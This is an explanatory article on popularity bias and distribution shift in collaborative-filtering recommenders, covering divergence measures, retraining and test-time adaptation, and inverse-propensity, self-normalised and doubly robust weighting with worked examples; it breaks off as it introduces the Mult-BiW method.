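# Invariant learning and causal debiasing for recommender systems under distribution shift

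## Collaborative filtering, popularity and distribution shift

Recommender systems rank the items in a catalogue, such as films, songs or products, by how likely each user is to want them. Most rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the recorded behaviour of many users, without needing descriptions of the items. People mostly click on what a service shows them, so a model trained on click logs learns patterns that reflect both people's tastes and the circumstances in which they clicked. When a season ends or a platform redesigns its front page, patterns that depended on the old circumstances no longer hold, and accuracy falls. Invariant learning methods try to prevent this loss by searching for relations that hold under many different conditions. Causal debiasing methods try to prevent it by modelling how popularity and exposure affect clicks, then removing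 or adjusting that effect.

### Learning from clicks

Most logs hold implicit feedback, such as clicks, purchases and viewing times, which a service records automatically. Older systems relied on ratings that people chose to give. Implicit feedback has no negative examples, since a missing purchase may mean that the user dislikes the item or has not come across it yet. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, pointed out that if the gaps are filled with zeros, a model flexible enough to fit its data exactly will predict zero for every item it could still recommend, and so cannot rank those items.

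The simplest backbone (the base recommender to which a correction is added) is matrix factorisation. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, a vector, and scores a pair by the inner product of the two:

s(u, i) = u₁i₁ + u₂i₂ + … + u_d i_d

The d positions have no meaning assigned in advance; training sets the numbers so that users who clicked on the same things end up with similar vectors. *LightGCN* (He, Li and colleagues, 2020), the other common backbone, starts from the same kind of vectors and repeatedly replaces each one with a weighted sum of its neighbours' vectors on the graph that links users to the items they clicked. It then averages the versions from all rounds, or layers, and scores pairs with the same inner product.

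Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the vectors that minimise the average loss on the training data. Two losses dominate. Bayesian Personalised Ranking (BPR), the pairwise loss that Rendle and colleagues introduced, takes a user u, an item i that the user clicked and an item j that the user did not:

BPR loss = −ln σ( s(u, i) − s(u, j) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The loss compares only two items at a time, and it is small when the clicked item outscores the other by a wide margin. Each correction shrinks as this margin grows, from a weight of 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.05 at a margin of 3.

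The softmax loss sets the clicked item against many unclicked ones at once. In the sampled form that recommenders usually use, with N standing for a random set of unclicked items:

softmax loss = −ln [ e^(s(u,i)/τ) / ( e^(s(u,i)/τ) + Σ_{j in N} e^(s(u,j)/τ) ) ]

Here s is often the cosine similarity, the inner product of the two vectors after each is scaled to length one. The temperature τ sets how much the hardest unclicked items count, meaning those the model currently scores highest. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Sampled Softmax Loss for Item Recommendation*, derived that an unclicked item at similarity x moves the user's vector in proportion to √(1 − x²) · e^(x/τ). An item at similarity 0.5 therefore counts about 48 times as much as one at 0.1 when τ is 0.1, and about six times as much when τ is 0.2. They found that values of τ between 0.1 and 0.2 work in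 practice. The softmax loss is also a form of distributionally robust optimisation.

### Scoring a ranked list

To judge a model, researchers hold back some of each user's clicks and check whether the items turn up near the top of the list. Suppose a user liked three held-back items and the model recommends five, of which the second and the fifth are hits:

| Rank | Liked? | Weight, 1 / log₂(1 + rank) |
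|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1.00 |
| 2 | yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | no | 0.50 |
| 4 | no | 0.43 |
| 5 | yes | 0.39 |

Recall@K is the share of the user's liked items that reach the top K, so Recall@5 is 2/3, or 0.67. NDCG@K also rewards placing them higher. It divides the summed weights of the hits (0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02) by the best possible total, which here comes from liked items at ranks 1, 2 and 3 (1.00 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13), giving 0.48. If the same two hits moved up to ranks 1 and 2, Recall@5 would stay at 0.67 and NDCG@5 would rise to 0.77. Papers mostly report K = 20, averaged over users, and the values are often tiny. *Taming Recommendation Bias with Causal Intervention on Evolving Personal Popularity* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a Recall@20 of 0.053 for LightGCN on Amazon-Music, a dataset of 5,541 users and 3,568 items. With baselines that low, a large relative gain can be very small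 in absolute terms.

### How popularity enters the vectors

Popularity affects the item vectors under both losses, even though neither loss has a popularity term, because every click on an item pulls that item's vector towards the vector of the user who clicked. An item with a thousand clicks is therefore pulled a thousand times, compared with five times for an item with five clicks.

The direction of the pulls matters as much as their number. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (Liu, Yin et al., 2025) shows that under BPR, the total pull on an item is proportional to its number of clicks times the average vector of the users who clicked. Popular items attract a broad crowd whose average is close to the average of all users, so they move the same way and line up along a common axis, while a niche item's few users average out to some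 direction of their own. The paper finds the common axis by subtracting the average vector of the least-clicked items from that of the most-clicked ones. In a LightGCN model trained on the film-rating dataset MovieLens-1M, an item's position along this axis correlated with its popularity at r = 0.99.

A made-up example with two-number vectors shows the effect on a ranking. The first number represents the popularity axis and the second a taste for slow documentaries. A blockbuster has the vector (3, 0.5) and a documentary has (0.5, 2). A user at (1, 1) scores the blockbuster 3.5 and the documentary 2.5, although on taste alone the documentary would score higher, 2 to 0.5. The documentary ranks first only if the user's taste for documentaries is stronger, as at (1, 2), where it scores 4.5 and the blockbuster 4.

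The axis also appears with losses other than BPR. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, broke the table of predicted scores into its singular vectors, which are independent patterns, ordered by strength, that add up to the table. Across three models, three datasets and three losses, the strongest pattern matched item popularity with a cosine similarity above 0.98. They also explained why models exaggerate popularity rather than just reproducing it. Short user and item vectors leave room for only a few patterns, and gradient training fits the strongest one first, while many weaker patterns, which carry individual taste, are still far from converged when training stops.

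For the softmax loss there is an exact statement. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, showed that if every item competes in the denominator and the temperature is 1, the best possible score is

s(u, i) = match(u, i) + ln p(i) + a constant for each user

where p(i) is the item's share of all clicks, and the match term measures how much more often this user picks the item than its overall share would suggest. Of two items that match a user equally well, the one with 100 times the clicks gets ln 100, about 4.6, added to its score, for every user alike. Cheng also checked the mechanism on shopping logs from Alibaba. Giving ln p(i) a separate term of its own cut the popularity component of the learned scores by 98.6%, at a small cost in how well the model predicted held-out clicks.

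Cheng's result suggests that popularity in the vectors may not be a defect of training, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a distortion that BPR produces. At Cheng's optimum, the pulls towards a clicked item and the pushes away from the rest cancel on average. The popularity term, ln p(i), remains and is accurate, because popular items do get more clicks in the log. Lin and colleagues found that longer vectors and longer training both reduce the exaggeration of popularity, but neither would remove ln p(i), which comes from the click log.

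The details of training do change how much popularity ends up in the scores:

- Many systems draw the unclicked items for the softmax loss from other users' clicks in the same batch, which makes popular items frequent negatives. Wu and colleagues showed that the best score then falls as popularity rises, so this version of the loss already contains a correction.
- Weight decay, a routine penalty on long vectors, works in the other direction. Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, found that it writes popularity into the length of item vectors even under losses that ignore length, and that accuracy dropped badly without it.
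- Extra LightGCN layers raised Recall@20 on the Gowalla check-in data and lowered the share of less popular items in the lists, according to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *How Graph Convolutions Amplify Popularity Bias for Recommendation?*.

Newer generative recommenders, which represent each item as a sequence of codes, have the same imbalance. *Echoes in Filter Bubble* (2026) finds that training pushes the codes of rarely clicked items away from users far more often than towards them, and traces the imbalance to these codes.

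### From the vectors to the lists, and back

Tan and colleagues found that the 20% of items with the most interactions on Amazon-Music made up 43.3% of the ground truth but 75.8% of LightGCN's recommendations. On Douban-Movie, a larger film dataset, the figures were 54.9% and 93.9%. The gap is so large partly because each list has only 20 places, so even a small bonus that popular items get in every user's scores can put the same few items in almost everyone's list. The 43.3% is also a doubtful measure of taste, since those clicks depended partly on what people had the chance to see.

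People then click on those lists, and the clicks become the next round of training data. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes this as a loop in which exposure shapes behaviour, behaviour shapes data and data shapes later exposure. Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues simulated this loop for 20 rounds on MovieLens-1M in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020). In each round they trained a model, produced a list for every user, let simulated users accept items with a probability that fell further down the list, and added the accepted items to the data. The average popularity of the recommended items rose over the rounds for all three algorithms they tried, most steeply for BPR, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's list shrank.

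Their arithmetic shows why the log's average popularity rises. If the log holds D interactions, users add K new ones per round, and the recommended items exceed the log's average popularity by θ, that average rises by Kθ/(D + K), and it keeps rising as long as θ is positive. The simulation favours this result because its users accept items by rank alone and never reject a popular item they know they would dislike. However, *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* (Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues, 2023) cites consistent evidence from a large field test at a North American retailer, where recommendations raised sales of niche items, raised sales of popular items more, and lowered the overall diversity of sales.

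The feedback loop also biases evaluation. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that only recommended items receive feedback, so test clicks have the same bias as training clicks.

### A fault in the ranking and a change in the world

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and that of the data it is used on. The change may be in what people see, what they like or who they are. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts interactions in the training data but stops predicting them when conditions change. For example, a film's box office may predict who watches it this month but predict little about who will watch it in a year.

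Popularity bias is a model's tendency to rank popular items higher than the user's own preference warrants. Popularity shift is a difference between training and test data in how interactions are spread over items, and it would happen even without the model. In *Invariant Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) give the examples of fashion changing with the seasons and takeaway orders differing between weekdays and weekends.

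Popularity bias can occur without popularity shift, and the reverse. If a researcher splits one log at random, training and test data are equally skewed towards the hits, so there is no popularity shift, and a biased model scores well by recommending hits because most of the held-back clicks are on hits too. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore follows the common practice of building test sets in which all items appear equally often. This deliberate shift exposes the bias, but it also favours methods that flatten popularity. Zhang and colleagues object that a flat distribution is also an assumption about the future, because next season's sales will be skewed again, towards different items.

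Klimashevskaia and colleagues reviewed 123 papers and found no single definition of popularity bias. Some papers use the term for recommending popular items more often than their popularity warrants, some for any emphasis on popular items, and some for the skew in the data itself. Most of the papers also assume that recommending popular items is harmful, which Klimashevskaia and colleagues dispute. An item may be popular because it is good, and a new user with no history is often best served by a few well-known titles. A method that removes all influence of popularity can therefore reduce accuracy as well as bias.

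The corrective methods all try to keep the part of the signal that is stable under distribution shift. They treat a click as the result of an invariant preference, which relates to behaviour in the same way under all conditions, and of something that varies, such as exposure, fashion or season. Zhang and colleagues express the ideal formally as a condition that popularity should add nothing to the prediction once the user's preference is known. In their film example, the stable part is an interest in the director or the cast, and the unstable part is the box office.

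Logs do not record preference separately from the other causes of a click. As Cheng notes, an item's click count can mix exposure, availability, position on the screen, repeated behaviour and real liking, and a model that fits the log perfectly reproduces this mixture. Identifying which part will last requires information from outside the log, and a method is only as good as that information. It may be an estimate of how likely each user was to see each item, a causal diagram, data from several periods or places, or a limit on how far conditions could drift.

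## Finding out which shift a recommender faces

Every correction relies on something that has stayed the same since training, so the first step in choosing one is to find out what has changed. Let X be what the model knows about a user and an item, and let Y be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The log is a sample from

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

where P(X) is how often each kind of user-item pair turns up and P(Y | X) is the chance of a click on a given pair. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, uses the standard names for the ways this can change. In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) does not. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not. In label shift, clicks become more or less common overall, while clicked and unclicked pairs each look the same as before. Label shift matters little for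 ranking, since it moves all the predicted chances up or down together and leaves their order alone.

Suppose a user clicks on 30% of the documentaries she sees and 10% of the comedies. If the service starts to show her four times as many documentaries, P(X) changes but the two percentages do not, and a model that learned them is still right. If she tires of documentaries and now clicks on only 5% of them, P(Y | X) has changed, and reweighting the old log cannot recover the new rate. Invariant learning is meant for the cases in between, where the relation between clicks and some features, such as a film's box office, has changed, but the relation between clicks and other features, such as its director, has not. It cannot help if every relation has changed.

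Covariate shift also does some harm in practice. A model with short vectors fits common pairs well but rare ones badly, and the rare pairs may become common.

### Four shifts and what survives each

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026) tests recommenders separately against popularity, temporal and exposure shift. A change in user preferences is a fourth kind of shift.

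| Shift | What changes | What may hold still |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity | How clicks spread over items, and what a high click count predicts | The link between taste and clicks |
| Temporal | P(X), P(Y \| X) or both, between an earlier and a later period | Slow-moving tastes and item properties, over a short enough period |
| Exposure | Which pairs people had the chance to click | How a user responds to an item once she sees it |
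| Preference | P(Y \| X) itself | Perhaps her broader tastes |

In *Robust Collaborative Filtering to Popularity Distribution Shift*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe popularity shift as a change in both the distribution of click counts and the chance of a click given the user's and item's counts. The second change causes most of the harm. An item with 10,000 clicks in the log may have been at its peak during training and much less popular by the time of the test, so the same count no longer predicts the same chance of a click.

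Exposure shift arises because the logging policy, the recommender in use when the log was recorded, determined what people saw. If Y records whether a user liked an item she had seen, only P(X) differs between the log and the full catalogue. If Y records clicks, and a missing click counts as 0, P(Y | X) differs as well. For example, suppose users of some type click on an item 20% of the time when they see it. The click rate in the log is 2% if the policy shows the item to a tenth of them and 10% if it shows the item to half, although their taste is the same.

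"Temporal shift" refers only to when the data were collected. A split by date usually mixes the other three kinds of shift and adds new users and items.

Preference change is the hardest case, but its difficulty depends on the model's inputs. *Dual Test-time Training for Out-of-distribution Recommender System* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a boy whose interests move from comic books to sports as he grows up. For matrix factorisation, which represents users only by their IDs, this is concept drift, because the same user is now less likely to click on the same comic. A model that also receives his age may face only a change in P(X), since sixteen-year-olds may like roughly what sixteen-year-olds liked before. A well-chosen feature can therefore let an invariance method handle a change that no such method could handle without it.

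### Measuring popularity shift

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the items' shares of interactions. If item i has share p_i in the training data and q_i in the test data, then

KL(train ‖ test) = Σ p_i · ln(p_i / q_i)

which is zero when all the shares match. Take three items with training shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and test shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

0.7 · ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.392 − 0.081 − 0.110 = 0.201

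Swapping training and test gives 0.227, so the direction matters. In their work on invariant collaborative filtering, Zhang and colleagues reported these values:

| Dataset | Training data | Test data | KL(train ‖ test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo!R3 (music) | Items users chose to rate | Items picked at random | 0.356 |
| Coat (clothing) | Items users chose to rate | Items picked at random | 0.175 |
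| Douban Movie | Earliest 70% of interactions | Latest 20% | 0.160 |
| Meituan (food) | Weekdays | Weekends | 0.011 |

Two random parts of one log also differ by chance, so these numbers should be compared with the KL divergence expected from chance alone. With k items, n training interactions and m test interactions, that is roughly (k − 1)/2 · (1/n + 1/m). For Douban Movie it is about 0.01, far below the reported 0.160. For Meituan it is about 0.03, more than the reported 0.011, so item popularity hardly differs between weekdays and weekends, though other things may. Coat has only 2,776 interactions on 295 items, and chance alone could produce about 0.2, so its 0.175 is weak evidence of a shift.

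KL values from different papers are hard to compare. Zhang, Ma and colleagues list one for each part of several of the same datasets. They apparently measure it against a flat distribution, since two of the test sets they built to be flat score 0.000. On Yahoo!R3, the training data scores 0.854 and the random test data 0.002. Because that test set is almost flat, 0.854 should be close to the 0.356 in the table, but it is not. The base of the logarithm, the direction of the divergence and any grouping of items can all change the value, so it is safer to compute it on one's own log, along with the value for a random split. Their list is still informative about Douban Movie, where the training data scores 1.471 and the later test data 1.428. Viewing was about as concentrated in the later period as before, but partly on different films.

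KL also becomes infinite if any training item has no test interactions, which is normal in a large catalogue. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids this problem by comparing each distribution with the average of the two. Its maximum is ln 2 (about 0.69) with natural logarithms, or 1 with base 2.

### An audit of two consecutive days

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-PAIR*, used the JS divergence to compare 27 May with 28 May in KuaiSAR-v2, a log of recommendation and search activity. The divergence was 0.381 for item popularity but 0.0003 for the mix of item categories. Only 29% of the second day's items and 49% of its users had also appeared on the first day. Part of the 0.381 must be chance, since each item had only about 2.5 interactions a day, but the contrast with the categories is too large to be accidental. On this service, a method could hope to carry over a taste for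 a category to the next day, but not the popularity of a single item.

Zeng and colleagues also tested a model trained on the five previous days on both days, without updating it. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a clicked item above an unclicked one, fell from 0.553 to 0.547, and its prediction loss rose from 0.667 to 0.692. NDCG@10 alone would not have revealed the shift, because it rose slightly, from 0.645 to 0.648. They attribute this rise to differences in the candidate items and click rate on the second day.

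A drop in a frozen model's accuracy does not show whether P(X) or P(Y | X) has changed. *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems* (2025) points out that drift combines changes in user behaviour, the system's interface and the outside world, and that people rarely know when or how much a dataset has drifted unless they study it closely. The cleanest check is to show a small share of users randomly chosen items in both periods. The logging policy then has no influence on what they see, so if a group of users clicks on a category less often than before, that group's response to the category has changed.

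### Is popularity a nuisance or information?

If popularity has shifted, the main decision is whether to remove it from the scores, which depends on why items are popular. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil*, attribute popularity to item quality, which they assume is fixed, and conformity, the tendency to click because others have clicked, which they assume follows recent clicks. They looked for both in datasets with ratings, such as Amazon, Ciao, Douban and MovieLens. When they sorted items into 30 groups by popularity, the average rating rose with popularity in many of the datasets, which suggests that popular items are often better. But for a large proportion of items, ratings were lower when the item had received more clicks in the previous half year, and they concluded that people were following the crowd to things they liked less.

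Neither result is clear-cut. The link between popularity and ratings was weak or negative in a considerable share of the datasets. The second result could also arise without conformity, because a fashionable item reaches people outside its core audience, who would rate it lower even if they had chosen it on their own.

*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (2022) cites ample evidence that social influence can turn early random differences into a lasting popularity ranking that does not match quality. *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality* (2017) found in simulations that some popularity bias raised the average quality of what people chose, as long as they also explored enough on their own. With too little exploration, the bias amplified early noise. The bias always made the popularity ranking match the true quality ranking less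 well, though only slightly when the bias was mild.

Some people, though, want what is popular. *Ranking with Popularity Bias* (2023) separates users who treat popularity as a hint about quality, because they cannot judge a video before watching it, from users who enjoy a video partly because it is popular. A ranker that ignores the effect of popularity on clicks does significant harm for the first group but may do reasonably well for the second.

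Removing the effect of popularity can also reduce accuracy. Zhang, Ma and colleagues applied a correction that gives clicks on popular items less weight to LightGCN on the Yelp2018 data. Recall@20 rose from 0.0069 to 0.0084 on a flat test set, but fell from 0.0938 to 0.0771 on test data as skewed as the training data. They argue that such corrections may gain accuracy on shifted data by losing it elsewhere, without generalising any better. This makes the correction a bad choice for a service whose future clicks will be skewed in much the same way as its past ones.

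An item's click rate, the share of people shown the item who clicked on it, is much less affected by exposure than its click count. If users who see items at random also respond better to the popular ones, popularity reflects quality and should stay in the score. If they do not, popularity mostly reflects exposure or fashion, and removing it does little harm, although a service may still want to add back a forecast of popularity when it ranks items, as some causal-graph methods do.

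### How fast accuracy decays

*Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026), a study of music and podcast listening on Spotify, measured how a model's accuracy changes without updates. The model, HSTU, reads a user's history in order and predicts the next item, and its training data ended on 1 January 2022. Its NDCG@10 was 3.0% below its initial value after a week, 8.1% below after a month, 11.8% below after a year and 30.9% below after three years. The early loss probably comes from new releases and passing hits, and the later loss from slower changes in taste and in the catalogue.

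Measurements from online shopping fit the first part of this pattern. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ELBO_TDS*, found that all the input features of a large e-commerce search recommender fluctuated from day to day, but that the changes did not build up much over time. They inferred that within a manageable period, preferences and item properties stay stable beneath short-lived disturbances, as invariance methods require. Their standard of stability is loose, though, because the standard deviation of the three-day click rate was less than four times its mean for most items, which still allows very large swings. Their main dataset also covers only 40 days, and the three-year loss at Spotify suggests that the stable part changes over longer periods.

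### Retraining, adapting at test time, or relying on invariance

Retraining requires the fewest assumptions, because fresh clicks reflect whatever has changed, including preference. But it can follow a change only after people have clicked, and it takes computing time. The Spotify study found that much of this computation is avoidable. Every six months, it continued training the model on only 20% of the new data. By one year, a random 20% had recovered 38% of the accuracy lost relative to training on everything. A 20% chosen to resemble recent listening while staying varied had recovered 72%, and 78% by three years.

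Zhu, Fu and colleagues compared daily retraining with three general invariant learning methods, IRM, V-REx and RVP, on shopping data. In one of their two set-ups, daily retraining reached an AUC of 0.800 for clicks and 0.890 for purchases, while the three invariance methods reached 0.780 to 0.783 for clicks and 0.843 to 0.845 for purchases. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of separating environments when change is continuous, and to the tendency of models that revisit old data to overfit outdated patterns. Because the three methods were general-purpose baselines for the researchers' own method, the result is weaker evidence about invariance methods designed for recommenders.

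Their own method combines the two approaches. It keeps the daily training and adds altered copies of each example, with click rates slightly raised or lowered and parts of the user's history hidden, to imitate the drift they had measured. It then trains the model to give all copies of an example similar vectors that still hold enough detail to reconstruct the original features. The AUC for clicks rose to 0.804, and in a two-week live test sales value per user rose by 2.33%. When a major promotion began during the live test, the hourly accuracy of the model with daily training alone dropped sharply, while that of the combined system dropped less and recovered faster.

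Test-time training updates a finished model on the users and items it is about to serve, before their clicks arrive. Yang and colleagues group the vectors of user-item pairs into clusters, which they treat as shared interests, and pull the clearest members of each cluster closer together. They argue that this suits an operator who has only a trained model, because causal methods often intervene during training and retraining is expensive. Without new clicks, the procedure can adapt to changes in P(X), such as a user's new income, but not to a change in what people with that income want. It also relies on the invariance that similar users still like similar things. *Test-Time Alignment for Tracking User Interest Shifts in Sequential Recommendation* (2025) adapts models that read a user's actions in order, using the time gaps between actions and the model's internal state. This approach is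 more likely to follow a change in preference because a user's latest actions already reflect the new interest.

When only a few new clicks are available, a very small update can do better than a large one. Zeng and colleagues froze a recommender and, on KuaiSAR-v2, learned a correction with three adjustable numbers, one that rescales the old score and two that weight each item's past click rate and like rate. They fitted it first on one day's full feedback and then on 0.5% of the next day's, and NDCG@10 rose from 0.602 to 0.631. Adding corrections that varied with the user raised it only to 0.632. Training took 0.6 seconds, against 22 for retraining the model. In a similar test on a smaller dataset, fine-tuning the whole model on so few clicks left NDCG@10 unchanged to five decimal places. Nearly all of the gain on KuaiSAR-v2 came from weighting the click and like rates, which measure how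 people respond to an item once they see it, so in this log the part of popularity that measures appeal carried over from one day to the next.

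## Correcting the training data with weights and counterfactual examples

Changing a recommender's training data can keep it from learning the logging policy's choices along with people's tastes. Weights make some logged examples count for more and others for less, so that the log resembles data from a different exposure policy. Counterfactual examples add cases that never happened, such as a user's response to a film that the service never showed her. Weighting requires an estimate of how likely each example was to enter the log, while adding counterfactual examples requires a source for the missing responses.

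### Inverse propensity scoring

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) compared showing someone an item to giving a patient a drug. In both cases the records hold outcomes only for the treatments that people received. Medical statisticians usually correct for this by weighting each outcome by the inverse of its probability of appearing in the records.

For U users and I items, let δ(u, i) be the model's error on a pair. The aim is a small mean error over all pairs, including those missing from the log:

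true mean error = (1/UI) · Σ δ(u, i), over all pairs

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) estimates this from the observed pairs alone, dividing each error by the pair's propensity P(u, i):

IPS estimate = (1/UI) · Σ δ(u, i) / P(u, i), over observed pairs

A pair contributes δ/P with probability P and zero otherwise, so on average it contributes P · δ/P = δ, which is its share of the true mean. This holds only if all the propensities are correct and nonzero.

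Suppose 100 users could each see two items:

| Item | Propensity | Users who see it | Error | Error ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |

The true mean error is (0.2 + 1.0)/2 = 0.60. The naive estimate averages the 90 observed errors, most of them on the easy item, and IPS corrects the imbalance:

naive: (80 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.0) / 90 = 0.29

IPS: (80 × 0.25 + 10 × 10) / 200 = 0.60

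If nobody ever sees B, the IPS estimate is 20/200 = 0.10 however bad the model is on B, because there are no observations of B to weight. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Opportunity of Causal Learning in Recommendation Systems*, describe exposure bias as a violation of positivity, the condition that every user-item pair has a nonzero chance of being observed. A service that always shows each user the same top 20 items violates positivity for the rest of the catalogue.

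### The price of large weights

The IPS estimate is right on average, but any single log can be far off. If each pair enters the log independently, the variance is

(1/UI)² · Σ δ² (1 − P) / P, over all pairs

which grows quickly as P approaches zero. In the example the standard deviation is 0.15, and item B causes 99.9% of the variance. If 13 users happen to see B instead of 10, the estimate rises to 0.75, and if only 7 do, it falls to 0.45.

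A common fix is clipping, which raises every propensity below some floor to that floor. With a floor of 0.2, each error on B counts 5 times instead of 10, and the estimate becomes (20 + 50)/200 = 0.35, which is 0.25 too low. Schnabel and colleagues' formula for the bias from wrong propensities gives the same gap. In that formula, a pair loses a share 1 − P/P̂ of its error, where P is the true propensity and P̂ is the one used, so B loses half. Clipping halves the standard deviation to 0.075, but the bias of 0.25 makes the typical error larger overall. With fewer than 27 users, clipping would give the smaller typical error. More data shrinks the variance but not the bias, so the best floor falls as the log grows.

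Setting a propensity too low does more damage than setting it too high. If the propensity is set to half its true value, the pair's contribution doubles, and if it is set to a hundredth, the contribution grows a hundredfold. A propensity that is too high can at worst remove the pair's contribution.

### Self-normalised and doubly robust estimates

The weights 1/P of the observed pairs add up to the total number of pairs, 200 in the example, only on average. When 13 users see B the weights add up to 230, and when 7 do, to 170. Self-normalised IPS (SNIPS) divides by the actual sum instead of by 200, which gives estimates of 0.65 and 0.53. These are much closer to 0.60 than the plain IPS estimates of 0.75 and 0.45. SNIPS has a small bias because its divisor also varies by chance, but its estimate is a weighted average of observed errors and so cannot leave their range. Plain IPS can leave that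 range. If 20 users saw B, it would estimate a mean error of 1.10, although neither item's error exceeds 1.

SNIPS is more useful for evaluating models than for training them. The sum of the weights does not depend on the model, so dividing the training loss by it does not change which model has the lowest loss.

Schnabel and colleagues tested both estimators on the MovieLens-100K film ratings after filling in every missing rating. They then hid 95% of the ratings, leaving high ones visible more often than low ones, and scored two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for some one-star films and had a true mean error of 0.102. The other predicted five stars for four-star films and had a true mean error of 0.026. The naive estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, which wrongly ranked the first predictor as the better one. IPS and SNIPS both matched the true values to three decimal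 places.

Doubly robust estimation adds a second model, which guesses the error on every pair. The guesses g(u, i) cover the whole table, and the weights correct them only where the log reveals the truth:

doubly robust estimate = (1/UI) · [ Σ g(u, i), over all pairs + Σ (δ(u, i) − g(u, i)) / P(u, i), over observed pairs ]

Suppose the second model predicts errors of 0.3 for A and 0.8 for B. These predictions add up to 110. The correction is 80 × (−0.1)/0.8 = −10 for A and 10 × 0.2/0.1 = 20 for B, so the estimate is 120/200 = 0.60. The standard deviation falls from 0.15 to 0.03 because the weights now multiply a gap of 0.2 on item B instead of an error of 1.0. Clipping B's propensity at 0.2 now gives 0.55 instead of 0.35. Plain IPS is the special case in which every predicted error is zero.

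The doubly robust estimator is named for its bias, which for each user-item pair is (P/P̂ − 1)(δ − g), where P is the true propensity, P̂ is the estimated propensity, δ is the recommender's actual error, and g is a second model's guess at that error. The bias is zero if either P̂ or g is correct, and it is the product of two small numbers if both are slightly wrong. However, both tend to be wrong for the same pairs. The second model usually learns from the observed pairs, so its guesses are worst for rarely seen items, whose propensities are also the hardest to estimate.

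Wu and colleagues trace the doubly robust method in recommendation to a 2019 paper by Xiaojie Wang and others, who train the recommender and the guessing model in turn. Later versions reduce the variance further or discard unreliable guesses. Most of this work concerns ratings, where a missing value means the user did not rate the item. In their work on listwise learning, Zhu and colleagues note that the method is hard to apply to clicks, because a click log does not distinguish items a user ignored from items she never saw.

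### Where propensities come from

A service that randomises its own lists knows the propensities because it sets them. Otherwise they have to be estimated, which Schnabel and colleagues did using two methods.

Their first method assumes that only the rating itself affects whether a user gives it, and applies Bayes' rule:

P(observed | rating r) = P(r | observed) · P(observed) / P(r)

The log gives the first two terms. The last, the share of rating r among all pairs, has to be estimated from a small sample of ratings on randomly chosen items. If users rate 2% of all pairs, and five-star ratings make up 30% of the log but only 5% of the random sample, the propensity of a five-star pair is 0.30 × 0.02/0.05 = 0.12. If one-star ratings make up 25% of the log and 50% of the sample, their propensity is 0.01, so each one-star rating gets 12 times the weight of a five-star rating.

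The second method needs no random sample. It fits a logistic regression that uses user and item features to predict whether a rating exists, and it assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the rating and the decision to give it. For the Coat data, the features included each shopper's age group and interest in fashion, and whether the shop had promoted the coat.

Matrix factorisation with these weights had lower error than the unweighted model on randomly chosen test items. The mean squared error fell from 1.891 to 0.989 on Yahoo!R3, with weights from Bayes' rule, and from 1.202 to 1.093 on Coat, with weights from logistic regression. The Yahoo!R3 comparison slightly favours the weighted model, which used about 2,700 random ratings that Schnabel and colleagues set aside from the test set. In their simulations, weighting still helped when the random sample was too small to give good propensities.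 However, a rating's visibility in those simulations depended only on its value, as Bayes' rule assumes here, so they are weak evidence about logs where other factors affect visibility.

### Item frequency as a propensity

For click logs, most methods set an item's propensity to its click count divided by that of the most-clicked item. Weighting each click by the inverse of this propensity gives every item the same total weight, so the model trains as if clicks were spread evenly over the catalogue.

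If the future shares q_i are known, the correct weight is q_i/p_i. Inverse-frequency weighting therefore assumes that all the q_i are equal. In the earlier KL example, the three items have training shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and later shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The correct weights are in the ratio 1 : 2.6 : 5.3, but inverse-frequency weighting gives 1 : 3.5 : 7, which overcorrects.

Weights based on true exposure also have a uniform target, in this case uniform exposure. Bonner and Vasile (2017) showed in *Causal Embeddings for Recommendation* that dividing each observed reward by the logging policy's probability of showing the item gives the same ranking as predicting rewards under fully random exposure. People can still prefer some items under random exposure. If a service shows two items to 1,000 users each, and 400 click on one and 100 on the other, exposure weights keep the four-to-one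 difference. Frequency weights give both items the same total, which removes the difference in appeal along with any difference in exposure.

### Mult-BiW

Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out to make frequency weights less fragile. Their method, Mult-BiW, changes the loss, the weights and the training schedule.

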